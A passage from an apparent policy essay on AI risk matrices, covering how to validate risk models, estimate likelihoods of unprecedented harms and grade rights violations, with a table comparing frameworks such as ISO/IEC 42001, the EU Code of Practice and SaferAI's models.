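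Validation is harder because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare a risk model with, and the model is meant to help prevent the first one. An insurer, by contrast, can compare a flood model with records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues propose partial checks. Researchers can test a single step, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a challenge, or vary one input at a time to see which guesses affect the result most.

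The computer worm from the EU Code example shows how the second check works. The developer multiplied a 20% chance of an attempt, a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 5% chance that the worm spreads, to get 0.1% a year. If the chance of an attempt could be between 15% and 25%, the result would range only from 0.075% to 0.125%. If the chance of spreading could be between 1% and 20%, the result would range from 0.02% to 0.4%. The developer should therefore study how worms spread before trying to forecast criminals' intentions more accurately. A matrix cell wouldn't show this because it doesn't record the separate probabilities.

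SaferAI researchers co-wrote this paper, both Oxford-led papers and SaferAI's own study. All four agree that developers should connect their tests to likelihood and severity, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be.

### Can anyone estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented harm?

A common objection to matrices is that they make guesses look like measurements, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI harm that has never happened. A permanent loss of control has no track record, but AI-assisted fraud and ransomware do. Even for fraud and ransomware, the effect of AI is getting harder to isolate. Jackson and colleagues note that as attackers use AI in less obvious ways, it will become difficult to find attacks without AI for comparison.

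Contrary to the next premise, a useful estimate can be possible without a track record, because an unprecedented disaster can consist of familiar steps. American nuclear regulators estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident this way in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. AI developers can do the same only in part, because they cannot test how many terrorists will try to misuse a model. Their estimates may be right only to within a factor of ten, roughly the accuracy that workshop participants hoped to get by combining many weak sources of evidence.

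The last premise, that putting such an estimate in a matrix gives it false precision, is true only for some ways of filling in the matrix. For example, if an expert thinks the chance of a harm over five years is between 0.1% and 10%, that range covers grades 1 to 4 on the UK register's scale. The assessor can avoid false precision by shading all four cells instead of entering a single 2.

The best reply to the objection is that an estimate can be useful without being accurate. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may disagree widely about the damage and still agree on which safeguard helps most. Here is an invented case:

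| | Risk model A | Risk model B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage now | $20 million | $2 billion |
| With better monitoring | $10 million | $800 million |
| With a stricter filter | $14 million | $1.5 billion |
| With identity checks | $18 million | $1.9 billion |

The two estimates of current damage differ by a factor of 100, but both risk models support monitoring. A company could reasonably start with monitoring, unless the models give the same result only because they share a mistaken assumption.

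But the reply doesn't help a company decide whether to release the AI model. If the company accepts at most $100 million of damage a year, it could release the model with no new safeguard if it used risk model A, but not even with the best safeguard if it used risk model B. Risk models also tend to cover only some of the routes to harm, so a company should treat their totals as minimums. Minimums can help it choose between safeguards, but they can't show that the remaining risk is low enough.

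The objection therefore shows that a matrix cell can't prove that an unprecedented risk is acceptable, but it doesn't rule out using rough likelihoods to decide what to work on first. As the MIRI essay argues, leaving likelihood out doesn't avoid guessing at it, because releasing a model implies a guess about how likely harm is.

### Do harms to rights fit on a severity scale?

The other main objection is that the severity of discrimination and other harms to human rights is difficult to estimate clearly, even with verbal grades. Ziosi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2025) on this point. The stronger view that such harms don't belong on a severity scale at all requires three premises.

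One objection to rating the severity of rights violations is that violating a right wrongs a person even if it causes no measurable loss. This is true, and the draft standard prEN 18228 accepts it, but severity doesn't have to mean loss. If an AI error causes the police to detain one innocent person for an hour and another for a year, both suffer a violation of the same right, but the second violation is worse. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method allows for such comparisons.

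Another premise, that different rights have no common measure, is mostly right. There is no obvious way to decide whether a year of covert surveillance is worse than being denied a job by a biased hiring tool. A company can respond by using a separate scale for each right and leaving some pairs of harms unranked. It then won't have a single list of priorities, and its managers will have to justify some choices in words.

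The strongest premise is that a violation counts as acceptable in a matrix once it is rare enough. Suppose a police force runs 100,000 facial recognition searches a year, and one in 10,000 leads to a wrongful arrest. Most scales would grade that likelihood per search as very low, yet the police arrest ten innocent people a year. If the matrix labels that cell "acceptable", officers may stop looking for ways to prevent the arrests. The label doesn't determine whether the arrests were lawful, and each of the ten people may have a claim against the police.

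This is a good reason not to use a matrix to decide whether violating a right is permissible, but a weaker reason not to grade such harms at all, because the likely alternative is to overlook them. Ziosi and colleagues observe that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that don't show up in a model's performance, such as those to fundamental rights. The reviewers also leave out such risks. SaferAI lists hacking, weapons, manipulation and autonomous AI research as the main risks a chatbot developer should cover, but not discrimination. Jackson and colleagues place algorithmic bias outside the scope of their paper.

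A company can meet most of the objection by first ruling out uses that the law forbids, whatever their likelihood, and then using severity grades to prioritise the remaining harms. For the police force, the register should record "ten wrongful arrests a year" instead of "very low".

### The six tests applied

In the table below, "yes" means that a use passes the test on paper, not that its ratings are accurate. The entries for ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Code reflect the minimum each requires, so a company that does more would pass more tests.

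The uses with the best estimates have the weakest link to decisions. SaferAI's cyberattack models and the survey of 272 experts both quantify uncertainty, but nobody has to act on the results. Capability thresholds and NAVER's matrix trigger specific actions, but neither includes a likelihood. Agreement between raters is still largely unmeasured, although it is one of the easiest things to test.

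| Use | Defined scales | Combining rule | Traceable evidence | Visible uncertainty | Link to decisions | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Required |
| Company register with the UK toolkit's scales | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | Not measured |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not measured |
| NVIDIA's hazard score | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Not measured |
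| Cohere's ratings | No | No | Partly | No | No | Not measured |
| NAVER's 2026 matrix | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Not measured |
| Capability thresholds at Google, Meta and OpenAI | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Not measured |
| *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not measured |
| SaferAI's cyberattack models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
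| UK National Risk Register | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not measured |
| Survey of 272 experts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
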